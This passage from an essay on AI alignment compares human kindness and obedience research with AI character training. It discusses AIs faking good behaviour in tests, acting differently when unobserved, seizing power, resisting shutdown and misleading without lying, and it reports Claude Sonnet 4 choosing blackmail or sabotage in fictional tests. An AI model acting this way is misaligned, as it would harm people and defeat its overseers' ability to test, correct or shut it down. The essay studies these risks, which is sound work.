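The results of the economic games and the weak link between stated benevolence and kind behavior both fit this objection. But it can't be the whole explanation, because some people give up meat for the sake of animals. Their example shows that people can care about the powerless, but it doesn't show that such care is common.

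Another argument is that even an AI that cared about people exactly as much as people care about each other might be unsafe. Imagine being stranded on an island, unable to look after yourself, with one randomly chosen stranger. You share no language, the stranger finds you repulsive, food is short, and nobody will ever find out how the stranger treated you. Many people would be reluctant to take that chance, which suggests that they don't trust human kindness on its own. If AI systems become far more capable than people, we may have as little to offer them as you would have to offer the stranger.

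The island is a thought experiment, and it combines so many disadvantages that people's reluctance may be weak evidence about any one of them. But the argument doesn't depend on anything so extreme. Suppose a generally kind ruler has 1,000 separate chances to do something terrible, and a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so each time. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Few people would worry about a neighbor with the same rate of lapses, because a neighbor can do much less harm.

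This figure assumes that a ruler's choices are independent, and it could be lower if they are not. If one ruler in a thousand would take every chance and the rest would take none, the probability of disaster would be 0.1 per cent. That would be a strong reason to want rulers, or AI systems, whose good conduct is extremely consistent. But copies of the same AI would presumably share the same weaknesses, so a bad system could fail in many places at once.

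Some people think AI models already meet ordinary human standards but are still not reassured. One is evhub, who works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) considered whether it would be better to trust what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection or what a median human would. Evhub thought the choice was close and would probably pick Claude, but was still very worried about future systems.

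### What optimists can reply

The argument about ordinary human standards doesn't defeat Turner's use of the premise, because he never proposed to stop at the average person. One of his allies compares his approach to the study of flight. No bird can lift a ton, but aircraft that carry hundreds of tons rely on the same aerodynamic principles. The ally argues that until researchers understand how people come to care, they can't be confident that the process would fail in a more powerful mind. That is fair, but the same gap in understanding also rules out confidence that it would work.

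Psychologists know little about what makes admirable people different, which is a problem for optimists who also argue that differences between people show what to copy. Personality scales did not predict who would quickly report the staged seizure in Darley and Latané's experiment. In Bègue's version of Milgram's experiment, more agreeable and conscientious people were more willing to give shocks. A designer who copied people with these traits might therefore copy some of the most obedient. Researchers would have to study the same people under several kinds of pressure to learn whom to imitate.

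The best reply is that designers have far more control over an AI than parents have over a child. Pope emphasizes that training methods can adjust a model's internal workings directly, which gives engineers more control even if they don't understand how those workings produce its behavior. He also thinks analogies with evolution mislead people, because machine learning differs from it in many specific ways. In a discussion of *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose*, his coauthor Nora Belrose adds that researchers can run many controlled experiments on an AI. They can train the same model repeatedly, changing one lesson each time, or put it through a version of Milgram's experiment before and after teaching it to refuse, neither of which anyone can do with a person.

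*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* explains why good results so far don't satisfy critics. Squirrels have never invented birth control, but that is hardly evidence about what they would do if they became much more intelligent. Similarly, an AI might behave well because it hasn't yet thought of the alternatives. Repeating an experiment a hundred times doesn't solve this problem if every system tested is too limited to think of them.

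### How human-like an AI's motives need to be

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether a safe AI would need values much like ours, as optimists and their critics often assume. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods will produce AI systems with a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligent one would remake the world to suit those drives and leave nothing that people value. Carlsmith thinks the drives may well be strange, but denies that this alone would lead to disaster.

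If an AI is going to rule the world and do everything it can to bring about the future it prefers, even a small error in its values could be disastrous. Carlsmith doesn't think anyone should build such a system. He wants AI systems that follow instructions safely, which mainly requires them to refuse to take certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. An honest person's refusal to lie is a good model for this. She won't lie today even to avoid telling five lies later, and she doesn't try to minimize the number of lies in the world.

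Such a refusal can tolerate some error. Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that matches honesty in all of the AI's training and tests. The two AIs will disagree in some unusual cases, but they may still agree in every case where a lie would be dangerous. Two honest people can also disagree about unusual cases and both be trustworthy. Carlsmith compares the task to recognizing cats. Image-recognition programs make some mistakes that no person would, but they can still be reliable enough to use. Small differences matter much more if the task is to create the most catlike image possible.

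In situationist terms, Carlsmith needs an AI to have only a local trait, not a global one, as long as it covers every situation in which the AI could do serious harm. Researchers may be unable to test those situations safely. An AI that never tries to seize power in tests where it has no chance of succeeding could behave differently when it does have a chance, much as an official might when people stop checking the accounts. It may also be faking its good behavior in the tests. Carlsmith would like developers to make the step from tests to real opportunities for harm as small as possible by testing a system thoroughly at a fixed level of ability before giving it more freedom.

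An AI pursuing a long-term goal may also find a way around its prohibitions. If it refuses to lie, for example, it might mislead people without saying anything false. Strange motives would make this harder to predict, and Carlsmith says developers should try very hard to avoid having to rely on AIs with such motives. The motives may turn out to be less strange, since AI models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character it wants its models to have, says the company expects Claude to reason with human concepts because of this training.

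The obedience studies suggest that following instructions shouldn't be the whole of an AI's character either, since Milgram's obedient participants did harm by following instructions. A better model might be a conscientious objector, who refuses to take part in something terrible but doesn't fight the people in charge. The man who apologized to Milgram's experimenter, offered to return his check and refused to give another shock did roughly that. An AI that behaved the same way would decline the order to delete the complaints but would still let people retrain it or shut it down.

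Researchers can now directly study how well character training carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well reduced this misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding examples of ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3 per cent, but training on lookalike scenarios did not improve results on separate audits. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model gave people thoughtful advice about their own dilemmas, reduced misconduct to about 1 per cent and did improve the audit results. Teaching reasons therefore seems to carry over better than teaching good behavior alone. But before this training, the model had behaved much worse in one test when the story gave it a name other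 than Claude, a detail about as trivial as finding a dime. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training still often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.
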